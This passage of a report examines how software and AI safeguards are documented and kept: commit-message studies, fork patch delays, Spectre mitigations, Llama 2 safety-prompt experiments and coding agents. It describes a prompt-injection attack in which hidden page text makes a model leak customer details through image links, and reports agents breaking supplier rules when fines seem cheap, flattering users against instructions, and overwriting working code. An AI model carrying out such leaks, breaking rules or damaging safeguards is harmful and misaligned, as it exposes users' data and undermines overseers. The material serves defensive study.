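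Developers who never see a notice may still search the change history to find out why something changed. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) repeated an earlier study on a larger scale, grading 50,673 messages from commits linked to known vulnerabilities. None earned the top grade, "excellent", which required the vulnerability's identifier, the type of weakness, its severity, and words for the security problem, the flaw and the action taken. On GitHub, 59% of messages were "poor" or "very poor", compared with 22% on other hosting platforms.

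Messages on GitHub also seem to be getting worse. Subtracting the counts up to August 2022 from those up to October 2025 leaves 9,940 newer messages, and 63% of them were poor or very poor, compared with 56% of the older ones. A standard format didn't appear to help. In Conventional Commits, a popular convention, each message starts with a label such as "fix:". Of the messages that followed it, 54% were poor or very poor, compared with 39% of the rest. But operating-system projects such as the Linux kernel have some of the most informative messages and mostly use their own conventions, so the difference may reflect the projects more than the format.

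Like the keyword counts for model cards, these grades are a weak measure of explanation. "Fix bypass bug" would count as "good" because it has words for the action, the security problem and the flaw.

Changes to prompts are even less likely to come with an explanation. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 repositories and examined 931 commit messages. Only 204 of the messages (21.9%) mentioned a prompt change, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". The other 62, about 7% of the total, gave specifics, but some of those described the change without giving a reason.

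Most of these prompts had nothing to do with safety, and developers may have explained some changes elsewhere, such as in a discussion. Still, judging by the figures, someone who inherits a prompt will rarely learn from the commit messages why a sentence is there. When the researchers tried to check whether documented changes had the intended effect, they found suitable test cases or example inputs in only 7 of 101 projects.

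A good message can be short. In 2025 a developer changed the default prompt in Llama Stack, a set of tools for building on Meta's models, and explained that the old prompt made models rely too much on calling tools. The developer included the old prompt's score on a test, 4 correct out of 20, and acknowledged that the test was small and the new prompt imperfect. A later developer can rerun those 20 questions and see the problem the change was meant to fix.

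### How long fixes take to arrive

Several studies have measured how long fixes take to reach a fork, which is a copy of a project that other people develop separately. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) measures how long patches from the text editor Vim took to reach its fork Neovim. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (2024) does the same for versions of Linux, and *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) follows 47 vulnerabilities through five currencies built on Bitcoin's code. *BlockScope* (2022) counts the days until a fork releases the fix, because users can't install it before then.

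| Fork | Delay |
|---|---|
| Neovim | Median of 37 days, with over a quarter of security patches taking more than three months |
| Amazon's and Android's versions of Linux | 100 days or more for about 20% of patches |
| SLE, a business version of Linux | More than 300 days for about 20% of patches |
| Dash, a currency based on Bitcoin | Usually 200 to 400 days |
| Qtum, which also uses Bitcoin code | 197 days for one fix |

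Delays in several of the currencies followed a regular pattern, which suggests that their developers imported Bitcoin's changes in batches on their own schedule. A clearer notice would help such a project only if it persuaded someone to import the change before the next batch.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much shorter delays in a study of 3,820 active forks on GitHub. Half of the 33,767 changes it traced reached the last fork that adopted them within about three days of being created, although a tenth took more than 50 days. These figures leave out forks that never adopted a change. The researchers also manually checked 153 cases in which a project appeared to lack a security fix that a related project had, and confirmed 83 (54%) as potential vulnerabilities. Their software had selected these cases as likely problems, so 54% isn't the share of all fixes that go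 missing.

In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) searched for popular forks that still had a serious flaw the original project had fixed. They audited 195 suspected cases and found 135 without the fix. In the other 60, the fork had already repaired the flaw in a way their method hadn't recognised, which is the kind of confusion a VEX statement could clear up. They contacted the maintainers and received 13 responses, 9 of which confirmed the flaw.

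The maintainers of Sony's community version of Linux for Xperia phones fixed its flaws within days of hearing about them, so a direct message was probably all they needed. But most of the maintainers who replied acknowledged the problem and lacked the resources to fix it. Better notices can help people who don't know about a flaw, but they do much less for these maintainers. An interim measure that takes five minutes may be more useful to them than a full explanation.

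None of these studies covers AI models, for which delays could well be longer. The maintainers of a forked program can often copy a repaired line of code, but the owner of a fine-tuned model usually can't copy a repair from the parent model's weights. They may have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired parent and test the result.

### When a trained safeguard fails

When someone reports a software flaw, it receives a CVE number, and databases such as OSV list the affected versions for anyone to look up. Failures of a model's refusal training have no equally established process. Meta's Llama 2 model card lists one address for problems with the model, another for problematic content it generates, and a third for bugs and security concerns. A user who found that the model gave dangerous medical advice could report it to Meta, but the card doesn't describe any way for Meta to pass the finding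 on to companies that had built on the model. Public collections of AI failures exist, including the AI Incident Database, but none seems to have the standing among model developers that CVE has in software.

In practice, disclosure often depends on researchers contacting the model's developer privately. Röttger and colleagues found that a model from the French company Mistral complied with most of their unsafe requests, and they shared the results with the company. Shortly afterwards, Mistral added a release note stating that the model was intentionally unmoderated, and offered a system prompt that downstream developers could add right away as a guardrail. With that prompt, the model fully refused 87.5% of the unsafe requests, up from 23.5%, but it still fully complied with seven of the 200. Full refusals of safe requests rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

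An ordinary advisory would not fit this kind of failure well. `weights_only` either had the flaw or didn't, but every model's refusals fail some of the time, so a laboratory has to decide which failures warrant a notice. A workable rule would be to publish one whenever a result in the safeguard record is no longer true. If the health assistant's record lists a 95% refusal rate for direct requests for dangerous doses, and a new test finds 70%, every developer who relied on the old figure needs to know about the change. A newly discovered jailbreak might also warrant a notice that leaves out the working prompt.

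Version numbers are less helpful too, since fine-tuning can change a model's refusals. The accurate VEX status for most derivatives would be "under investigation" until their owners tested them, so a notice about a trained safeguard needs to include a test. The laboratory could post the notice on the page of every derivative that names the health assistant as its parent, but it wouldn't reach developers whose models don't name a parent or companies running a private copy.

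## Deciding whether to keep, adapt or remove a safeguard

Suppose a travel company takes over an open-source booking assistant that reads hotels' web pages to answer customers' questions. The company wants the assistant to show photographs, but the program deletes every image link from the model's answers before displaying them. To the new developer this looks like a leftover from an old page layout, and removing it would take a minute. (The example is invented.)

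Deleting the links prevents data theft. Hidden text on a hotel's page could instruct the model to write an image link to an attacker's server, with the customer's name and travel dates at the end of the address. Browsers load images automatically, so the customer's browser would send those details to the attacker as soon as the answer appeared. A developer can't learn this from a line of code that deletes links, so they need another way to find out before deciding whether to keep, adapt or remove it.

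### A procedure for the downstream developer

1. Find the safeguard record. If the copy doesn't include one, look on the original project's page, then in the change history and bug reports, and then ask the upstream developer.
2. Check whether the threat exists in this product. The theft requires pages written by strangers, private details in the conversation, and a browser that loads images by itself. The booking assistant has all three. An internal tool that reads only the company's own hotel descriptions would not.
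3. Check each assumption. The upstream developer may have assumed that the model had no other way to send data out. If the travel company has since let the assistant send email, deleting image links no longer closes off the theft, and the company needs more protection than it inherited.
4. Test the product with the safeguard and without it, on a closed copy with invented customers. Use pages with hidden instructions to measure the protection, and ordinary questions to measure the cost.
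5. Choose whether to keep, adapt or remove the safeguard.
6. Record the choice, the reason for it and what would change it.

The travel company could adapt the safeguard by copying the hotels' photographs to its own server and allowing image links only to those files. An attacker's link would still disappear. The note for the next developer could be this short:

> "We allow images from our own photo server and delete all other image links, because a hotel's page could cause the model to send customer details inside a link. In our test, none of the 300 pages with hidden instructions caused a leak. We should check this again if the assistant gets any new way to send data, or if outsiders can read the photo server's logs."

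The second and third steps usually narrow the options considerably.

| What the developer finds | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The threat exists and the assumptions hold | Keep the safeguard, or adapt it if it costs users too much |
| The threat exists but an assumption has failed | Adapt the safeguard or add another |
| Another safeguard already stops the threat | Remove it after testing, and record that the product now relies on the other one |
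| The threat doesn't exist here | Remove it, and record what would bring the threat back |
| Nobody can tell | Keep it for now and set a date to look again |

How a developer asks upstream affects the answer. The Debian maintainer who asked about OpenSSL pasted two lines of code without naming the functions they came from, and got bad advice. A better question includes the file, function and version, a description of the product, and the proposed change. Asking "What could go wrong if we do this?" is also better than asking "Can we remove this?", which is easier to answer with a quick yes.

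### When no record exists

Many developers will get no answer, because the project has closed or the person who wrote the code has left. They can still work backwards from what the safeguard does. The travel company's developer could switch off the deletion on an isolated copy, give the assistant a wide range of pages, including hostile ones, and see what new content reaches the screen. The only difference would be image links. The developer could then consider who might benefit from putting one there, or ask someone who tests software for security flaws.

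The result is a guess, and the new record should label it as one. A later developer who reads "We think this prevents data theft, but we couldn't confirm it" knows to keep looking. Without the label, they would mistake the guess for the upstream developer's own reason.

If the purpose remains unclear, the decision depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone would notice it. Suppose an unexplained rule makes a chatbot add a line of advice to every answer. The company could drop the rule for 1% of users, watch for complaints, and restore it with one command. Testing the image links this way would be reckless, because customers wouldn't notice the theft and so wouldn't complain. Where the possible harm is serious and hard to see, the safeguard should stay until someone understands it, even if it is a nuisance. But the developer should set a date to review that decision, or the company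 may end up with a line that nobody dares to change, as OpenSSL did.

A developer cannot switch off a safeguard that was trained into a model's weights. They can compare the model with its parent or with a version trained to stop refusing, but those models will differ in other ways too, so the comparison isolates the safeguard's effect less precisely than switching it off would.

### Choosing processor protections by threat

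Linux administrators used to face a hard version of this decision. Modern processors save time through speculative execution, which means guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, Meltdown and related attacks, which use traces of this early work to read protected data. The fixes slowed processors significantly, according to Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025).

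The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, gained a separate setting for one flaw after another. In *Attack vector controls for speculation mitigations*, Kaplan (2024) counted more than a dozen and observed that only a security expert could understand them all and know when it was safe to disable them. An administrator who wanted to regain the speed lost to these protections could use `mitigations=off`, but that removed all of them.

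Kaplan, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, proposed letting administrators choose protections by threat. Kaplan explained in *[PATCH v6 00/21] Attack vector controls (part 2)* that many users don't know the details of the flaws but probably know what they use their system for. The controls arrived in Linux 6.17, according to LinuxSecurity's *Fine-Tuning Security with Attack Vector Controls in Linux Kernel 6.17-rc2*. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* page describes five kinds of attack and when an administrator might do without protection from each. In the table, a virtual machine is a simulated computer, and the host is the real computer it runs on. A cloud company may run many customers' virtual machines on one host.

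| Attack | What happens | When to consider turning protection off |
|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | A program reads the kernel's data | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| User-to-user | A program gets data from another program | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| Guest-to-host | A virtual machine reads data from the software that runs it | No untrusted virtual machines |
| Guest-to-guest | A virtual machine gets data from another one | No untrusted virtual machines, or only one |
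| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine spies on work that shares its processor core | The system keeps untrusted work from sharing a core |

A cloud company would keep the guest protections because it rents virtual machines to strangers. A laboratory that runs only its own programs on its own server might turn off the user-to-kernel and user-to-user protections with `mitigations=auto,no_user_kernel,no_user_user`. Kaplan left the existing defaults alone, so an administrator who changes nothing keeps the same protections as before.

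The page also explains that user-to-user protection depends partly on user-to-kernel protection, which isn't clear from their names. The kernel keeps a map of all the computer's physical memory, so a program that can read the kernel's data can use that map to reach other programs' data. If an administrator turns off user-to-kernel protection but keeps user-to-user protection, programs are therefore less protected from each other than the setting suggests.

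Kaplan's commit message for the documentation (2025) gives the reason for keeping those two settings separate. The kernel's developers control which code runs inside the kernel, so they may be able to reduce the risk to it later, but they usually don't control the code in other programs. A successor might reasonably want to merge the settings to simplify them, and can first check whether this is still true.

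Choosing by threat also saves work when researchers find a new flaw. The kernel's developers assign the flaw to the attacks it makes possible, and the administrator's earlier choice covers it automatically. They did this for a flaw called VMSCAPE in September 2025, as WireGuard's copy of the kernel's change history shows. A 2024 list of flaws judged irrelevant would have needed another expert review.

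An administrator could still misjudge what is trusted. The documentation gives single-user systems as an example of machines without untrusted programs, but a person working alone can still run a stranger's code. They might do so unknowingly by loading a downloaded model file in an old version of PyTorch. The documentation adds that attacks exploiting these flaws from inside a web browser's sandbox have generally not been demonstrated. If someone demonstrates one, the advice for single-user machines will need to change.

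Neither the documentation nor Kaplan gives a figure for the speed gained, which would vary with the processor and the work. Kaplan (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 00/56] Dynamic mitigations*, says only that the slowdown from the protections "can be significant", and proposes letting administrators change them without restarting the computer. That would also make it much easier to compare a machine's speed with and without each protection.

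### Dropping a redundant graphics protection

In 2025 Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, removed a Spectre protection from its version of Intel's Compute Runtime, which programs use to run calculations on Intel graphics chips. The threat still existed, but Canonical and Intel concluded that another safeguard already dealt with it.

According to a statement quoted on Schneier on Security, the two companies' security teams agreed that the kernel already protected against Spectre, and that the software's build gives a clear warning to anyone using a modified kernel without those fixes. They concluded that the extra protections "no longer offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* attributes the statement to Shane McKee, a software engineer at Canonical.

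Canonical estimated in its bug report that removing the security mitigations for Intel's graphics chips would improve performance by "up to 20%", and said there were no known exploits, according to Fudzilla's *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (2025). Intel had already turned the protection off in its own prebuilt copies of the software, so Ubuntu's users had been losing performance to a safeguard that the upstream developer no longer supplied. The gain applies only to Linux programs that use OpenCL or Level Zero, two ways of sending calculations to a graphics chip, and PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute* notes that no game uses either.

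The companies didn't rule out every attack. Khan notes in *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* that the change might still open an unknown avenue for hackers. "No known exploits" is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because attackers have little reason to study a flaw while a protection blocks it. Schneier on Security still agreed with the tradeoff, arguing that these attacks are hard to get working and that there are much easier ways into a computer.

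The decision also depends on the kernel's protections staying on. An administrator who uses `mitigations=off` turns off the kernel's Spectre protections, and might do so believing that other software has its own. Canonical's warning is for people with modified kernels, but this administrator has only changed a setting on an ordinary one. If the warning appears only when someone compiles the software, people who install Ubuntu's ready-made package won't see it. Removing the graphics protection and turning off the kernel's can each be sensible alone, but doing both could leave a computer with neither. To prevent this, the note about the graphics protection should appear where people change the kernel's settings as well as in the graphics software.

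Canonical had good reasons for the change, but not every notice of it points to them. McKee's public notice, *intel-compute-runtime 24.52.32224.13-0ubuntu4 (Accepted)* (2025), consists of one line, "Disable GPU Spectre mitigations", and the number of the bug report. In July, McKee proposed the same change for Ubuntu 24.04 in a second notice. Debian made the change in August with the same wording but gave no bug number or reason. A day later, Ubuntu's development version adopted Debian's package, and Aaltonen's notice of that update (2025) has no bug number either. A developer reading only the newest entry would find no pointer to the reasoning, although Ubuntu's older entries still have one.

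Gentoo's developers chose differently. Gentoo is a version of Linux whose users typically compile their own software, and its 2026 build file leaves the protection on unless the user sets an option called `disable-mitigations`. This suits people who might be running unusual kernels, but each of them has to work out whether the protection is redundant.

### A safety prompt that works best when training leaves it out

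Canonical could decide largely by reasoning about what each layer did. Such reasoning is less reliable for trained models, as an experiment with Llama 2 shows. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers who fine-tune a model on harmless data and then deploy it should include a safety prompt during fine-tuning, during deployment, both or neither. Their main prompt was the one Meta had withdrawn as the Llama 2 default in 2023.

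The usual advice is to make training resemble use as closely as possible, so a careful developer would probably include the prompt in both. Lyu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their training data included GSM8K (school maths problems), ChatDoctor (medical conversations) and OpenOrca (general instructions and answers). After training, they sent each model 400 blunt harmful requests from DirectHarm4, a set they had compiled. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a failure. The table gives the failure rates.

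| Where the safety prompt appeared | Llama 2, maths | Llama 2, OpenOrca | Llama 2, ChatDoctor | GPT-3.5, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.00% | 36.25% | 3.05% | 22.75% |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.83% | 18.50% | 1.75% | 36.25% |
| Use only | 1.08% | 2.50% | 1.50% | 4.50% |
| Both | 18.08% | 21.50% | 3.75% | 27.00% |

Fine-tuning without the prompt and restoring it in use gave the lowest failure rate in every column. The lead over "fine-tuning only" is too small to mean much for ChatDoctor, but it is large for the other three. In three of the four columns, including the prompt both in fine-tuning and in use was worse than never using it. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 failed on 2.75% of the requests without the prompt and on none with it, so training on school maths had caused most of the failures. Lyu and colleagues report the same pattern for Mistral.

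The best combination lowered accuracy on the maths problems only slightly. Llama 2 solved 30.0% of them, compared with 33.5% when the prompt was in both places and 20.3% before fine-tuning without the prompt. These figures don't cover false refusals, which the same prompt made much more common in Meta's original model, so a developer would have to measure those separately.

Lyu and colleagues suspected that apparently harmless examples can teach a model to comply too readily, and that it does so most when a request has the same format as those examples. Adding the prompt only when the model is in use changes the format. The model then seems to combine the skill it learned in fine-tuning with the caution it already attached to the prompt. This explanation fits the table, but Lyu and colleagues call their understanding "quite limited", and the experiment doesn't show what happens inside the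 model.

A developer could not have predicted the result by reading the prompt. Its wording was identical in the "use only" and "both" rows, where Llama 2's failure rates after maths training were 1% and 18%. The rates differed because the "both" model had also been fine-tuned with the prompt, which the prompt's text doesn't show. A developer who assumed that more safety reminders are safer would have chosen "both", one of the worst options. The upstream developer could prevent this mistake by including the instruction "Leave this prompt out of fine-tuning data and add it in use" in the safeguard record, along with the rates for all four combinations.

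Another common remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 of them, failures on DirectHarm4 fell to 2.5%, even with the prompt present during both training and use. They then wrote 100 requests that began like a maths problem and ended by asking for a social media post encouraging something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The same model failed on 12% of these, compared with 4% when the prompt was present only during use. The refusal examples had mainly taught the model to recognise requests similar to those in the examples.

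All three models date from 2023, and developers now train some models much more heavily to obey the system message, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This could make a safety prompt more effective after fine-tuning, or change which combination works best. A developer with a current model should therefore test all four combinations rather than assume the result still holds. This takes only two rounds of fine-tuning, since each trained model can be tested with and without the prompt.

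### How many tests are enough

The choice of test can matter as much as the number of tests. The Llama 2 model that was fine-tuned and tested without the prompt failed on 11% of DirectHarm4 but only 0.26% of AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests. A developer who used only AdvBench would have thought the fine-tuning was harmless. DirectHarm4 doesn't represent real requests either, because Lyu and colleagues chose the kinds that fine-tuned models tend to get wrong. A product should be tested on requests like those its users are likely to send.

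Suppose the travel company runs 300 such tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, each test would have a 99% chance of passing, and the chance that all 300 passed would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A system that fails 1% of the time would therefore get through 300 tests without a failure only about 5% of the time. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the company can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. For any reasonably large number of clean tests, n, there is a handy approximation:

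highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tests. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many hostile pages the assistant reads and how much harm each failure does. If it reads 2,000 a month, a 1% failure rate could leak up to 20 customers' details in that time.

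Lyu and colleagues' results show why zero observed failures should be treated as an upper limit on the failure rate. They report no failures in 400 requests for the original Llama 2 with its safety prompt, but elsewhere in the paper they report a rate of 0.75%, or three in 400, for the same model and prompt. The two results are compatible because the upper limit for 400 tests with no failures is also 0.75%.

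The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten hidden instructions are closer to ten tests than to 300, because a model that resists one wording of an instruction will probably resist the others.

To find out what a safeguard contributes, the developer should run the same tests with and without it and look at the cases where the results differ. Suppose 12 of 300 pages cause a leak without the safeguard and three do with it. Two pages cause a leak either way, ten only without the safeguard, and one only with it. If the safeguard made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1% of the time, so the safeguard is probably helping. If nothing leaks in either condition, the test pages may be too easy to show whether the safeguard helps.

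This arithmetic doesn't cover attackers who adapt, because it treats the tests as a random sample of what the product will face. Attackers choose their requests and keep trying after a failure. Even one who guessed at random, with a 1% chance each time, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attackers do better because each refusal gives them a clue about what to change. Once a wording works, they can reuse or publish it, and the safeguard may fail against that wording close to 100% of the time, however rare it was in the company's sample.

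Protection against attackers needs a different test, in which skilled testers who know how the safeguard works have a fixed amount of time to defeat it. The record should give the result as effort, such as "two testers found no way past this in 40 hours", because a percentage would suggest that the next attacker's requests will resemble the last 300.

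## When an AI agent maintains the code

The travel company's developer might never look at the line that deletes image links, because they could ask a coding agent to make the booking assistant show photographs. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, and it can finish a task like this with little supervision. It would find the line, decide what to do about it and write the commit message, so the person responsible for the safeguard might never read the record. Rabbi and colleagues took their sample from a public dataset that already held over 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents in August 2025.

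### What an agent reads before it edits

Many projects contain an instruction file for agents, usually called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, that describes the project and sets rules. Tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex load this file automatically at the start of a session. The agent then opens the code that appears relevant to its task, including any comments, and can run the project's tests. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) points out that agents can also read the change history with ordinary commands such as `git log`. However, an agent may not do this unprompted, and it may also miss a safeguard record in a separate file unless something it already reads mentions the record.

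The instruction file is therefore the surest place to mention a safeguard, but few developers use it for this. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.8% of 2,303 such files covered security, while 75.9% covered test procedures. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined files from 1,867 repositories and found that only 0.9% of instructions recorded why someone had added them.

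Pasting whole safeguard records into the file would probably backfire. The median file already holds 39 instructions, and Chakrabarti cites evidence that models follow instructions less well when given more of them. One line would be enough for the booking assistant: "Before changing how answers appear on screen, read `image_links.md`."

### Lore: reasons in the commit message

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes storing the reasons in commit messages instead. Git, the program most projects use to track changes, lets programmers end a message with labelled lines called trailers. Lore defines nine labels, all optional. An entry for the travel company's safeguard might look like this (the details are invented):

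```
Stop hotel pages from leaking customer details

Hidden text on a page can make the model put customer details in an image link. Browsers load images automatically, so we allow images only from our own photo server.

Constraint: The assistant reads pages written by strangers
Rejected: Tell the model to ignore hidden text | some pages still worked
Rejected: Delete every image link | customers want photographs
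Confidence: high
Scope-risk: narrow
Reversibility: clean
Directive: Rerun the leak test before allowing another server
Tested: 300 pages with hidden instructions, no leaks
Not-tested: Pages in languages other than English
```

Before editing a file, an agent would run a command that prints all earlier entries for that file. The rejected alternatives in those entries should keep the agent from retrying a failed idea. Stetsenko argues that such entries take little effort to write, because an agent that has just made a change already has the reasons in its working context. The message is also permanently attached to the change it explains.

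That permanence makes a message hard to correct after its constraint stops being true. Lore includes a command for finding constraints that may be out of date, but somebody has to run it. The message is also lost when a developer copies the files without their history. A code comment would be copied too, and the agent would see it on opening the file. Stetsenko fairly objects that comments are routinely inaccurate, but an agent can write an inaccurate commit message just as easily.

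The paper reports no test of Lore but proposes one in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary messages. With only one team on each side, a difference in results could easily come from the teams rather than from Lore. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that giving an agent the project's history doesn't ensure that it uses the history well. Its experiments did not vary the quality of the messages, so they don't show whether better messages help.

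### Do agents follow written rules?

The case for writing safeguard records for agents depends on three separate claims: agents follow written rules, they follow them better when they know the reasons, and they preserve a safeguard while editing the code around it. Most of the evidence is about the first claim.

AI agents can follow a simple, clear rule almost perfectly. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol had to extend programs in which all six existing examples did the opposite of what the experimenters wanted. The agents copied the examples and failed in all 60 runs without a rule, but succeeded in all 60 runs when the instruction file included one.

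Results from real projects are much more mixed. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote automatic checks for instructions in real files and ran them on commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They could evaluate 2,053 instructions. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none.

These figures are rough. More than a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so each of those could score only 0% or 100%. In a manual review of 94 checks, only 71.3% correctly measured what the instruction asked for. Some of the faulty checks were too strict because they required something the instruction gave only as an example, while others passed commits without any evidence about them. Only 18 of the evaluated instructions concerned security, which is too few to show whether agents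 treat such rules differently.

The wording of a rule probably explains some of the failures. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) compared 17,930 turns of career-advice conversations with the instructions given to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. The chatbot followed countable rules, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never challenged them gently, though it had been told to. GPT-4o is an old model and career advice isn't programming. Still, "Allow images only from our photo server" seems a safer instruction than "Be careful with images", if only because someone can check whether the agent obeyed it.

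An agent can also understand a rule and still fail to carry it out. *ICLWorld* (2026) reports that this usually happened when agents had to apply a user's rule to tasks on a computer or with a robot. GPT-6 Astra completed between 48.6% and 75.7% of the computer tasks, depending on which of three versions of the rule it received, but it completed only 37.8% of them under every version. A company whose agent explains the image rule well therefore hasn't learned much about what the agent will do.

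### When a penalty looks like a price

Adding information to a rule can make compliance worse. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as chatbots that recommend suppliers to a company's employees. The system prompt included a regulation about suppliers with an environmental certificate, which applied to purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Across different wordings and penalties, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

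Gemini 3 Flash always complied when told that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of a penalty. Compliance fell to 34% when it was also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. That fine equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it was cheaper on average when an audit was unlikely. Compliance returned to 100% when the prompt described a large fine and a likely audit.

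With the small fine, only Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B fell dramatically, from 100% compliance to 48%. Five of the 12 models stayed at 100%, and several of the other drops were small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 trials. The results for this wording therefore don't support Okamoto and colleagues' claim that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models.

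A fine also differs from a rationale because it gives only the cost of breaking the rule. But the result may matter for how a record lists a safeguard's drawbacks. The medical filter's record gives false-alarm rates so that a developer can choose a threshold. An agent instructed to reduce complaints might interpret the same figures as permission to choose the threshold itself, so the record should also state who may choose it.

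The wording also affects compliance. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally, without saying what it required or mentioning a fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance fell from 100% to 60% and Gemma's to 32%. A safeguard record for agents should probably include a direct instruction as well as a description.

### Do reasons help?

Chakrabarti's experiments come closest to testing this, although they concern agents that maintain instructions rather than follow them. One copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 had to work out the hidden requirements of writing tasks, such as using a certain word exactly five times, while another copy did the writing. After each round, the first copy learned of some failures and could add or delete instructions for the second. In one version, it could also attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure behind it, the suspected cause and how well the instruction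 had worked. The second copy never saw these comments.

After 51 rounds, the instruction lists without comments were 211% longer than a reference list, while those with comments were 1.4% longer. Both kinds met 44% of the requirements. Maintainers that knew why each instruction was there could apparently delete the ones they no longer needed. In a shorter experiment, maintainers that received comments from unrelated tasks also kept their lists short, but those lists met fewer requirements, presumably because the maintainers had deleted instructions that were still useful.

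In a small test on real instruction files, another model first reconstructed the reasons for the instructions from each project's history. The maintainer then deleted 17.1% of the instructions, compared with 6.0% without the reasons, and agents using the shorter files met 44.2% of the requirements instead of 37.6%. These results are encouraging for safeguard records, but Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning. A recorded reason can be wrong or incomplete, and removing a needed safeguard does much more harm than keeping an unnecessary formatting rule.

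None of the experiments described here compared agents given only a rule with agents also given the reason for it, to see which followed the rule better in new situations. They therefore can't show whether agents follow rules better when they know the reasons, or whether training a model on the reasons would help. Testing this would be cheaper with agents than with human developers. The homework-helper trial, which needs about 340 developers, could instead use 340 runs of an agent. But repeated runs of one model on one program would be weak evidence about other models or programs, so the organisers would need to test a range of both.

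### Do safeguards survive an agent's edits?

An agent can follow every rule in the instruction file and still damage a safeguard that no rule mentions. Rabbi and colleagues ran a security scanner on the 675 security-related pull requests in their sample, most of which were presumably meant to improve security, and found that 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new weakness. These were scanner alerts rather than confirmed attacks, and a new weakness isn't always a lost safeguard.

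AI agents can delete too little code or too much. According to *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026), models tend to leave in code that a change should have removed. This might protect an unexplained safeguard by accident. But even when GPT-5.6 Sol knew what to remove, it failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. An agent that deletes too much could remove a safeguard along with the obsolete code next to it.

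An outdated record can cause damage. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code this way. Adding one sentence raised the share of both agents' choices that matched the existing code from about 4% to 91%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting working code.

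Following the existing code isn't always right for a safeguard. If an earlier edit broke the image check, the error is in the code rather than the record. It would be better to instruct the agent to stop and report the conflict. When given the extra sentence, both agents did report the conflicts they found.

So far, the evidence that written reasons help agents preserve safeguards is indirect. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) runs the same security checks before and after each AI repair, and counts a regression when a check that passed before the repair fails after it. A researcher could test the effect of written reasons directly by using this measure on a set of inherited safeguards, with and without their written reasons.

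### A written reason or an automatic test

Automatic checks have a better record than written rules alone. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned the rules in instruction files into checks that flagged violations and let the agent try again. Across 300 programming tasks, compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the text alone. Some of the checks blocked forbidden commands, so the improvement didn't come only from testing finished code.

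The travel company could write a test like this one:

```python
def test_outside_images_are_deleted():
    answer = image_link(server="outside", data="Ana Ruiz")
    assert "Ana Ruiz" not in clean(answer), (
        "Image links can leak customer details. "
        "Read image_links.md before changing this."
    )
```

The test passes a dangerous link straight to the function that cleans up answers, so it doesn't run the model and gives the same result every time. If an agent removes the safeguard, the test fails and prints the reason the safeguard exists. Even if the agent never opened the record, it gets the explanation just after making the mistake, as the programmers did in Gorski and colleagues' experiment.

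The test and the written reason catch different problems:

| What happens | Automatic test | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the safeguard while tidying up | Fails immediately | Helps only if the agent reads it |
| An agent builds a new chat page that skips the cleaning function | Still passes | Can lead the agent to add the safeguard there |
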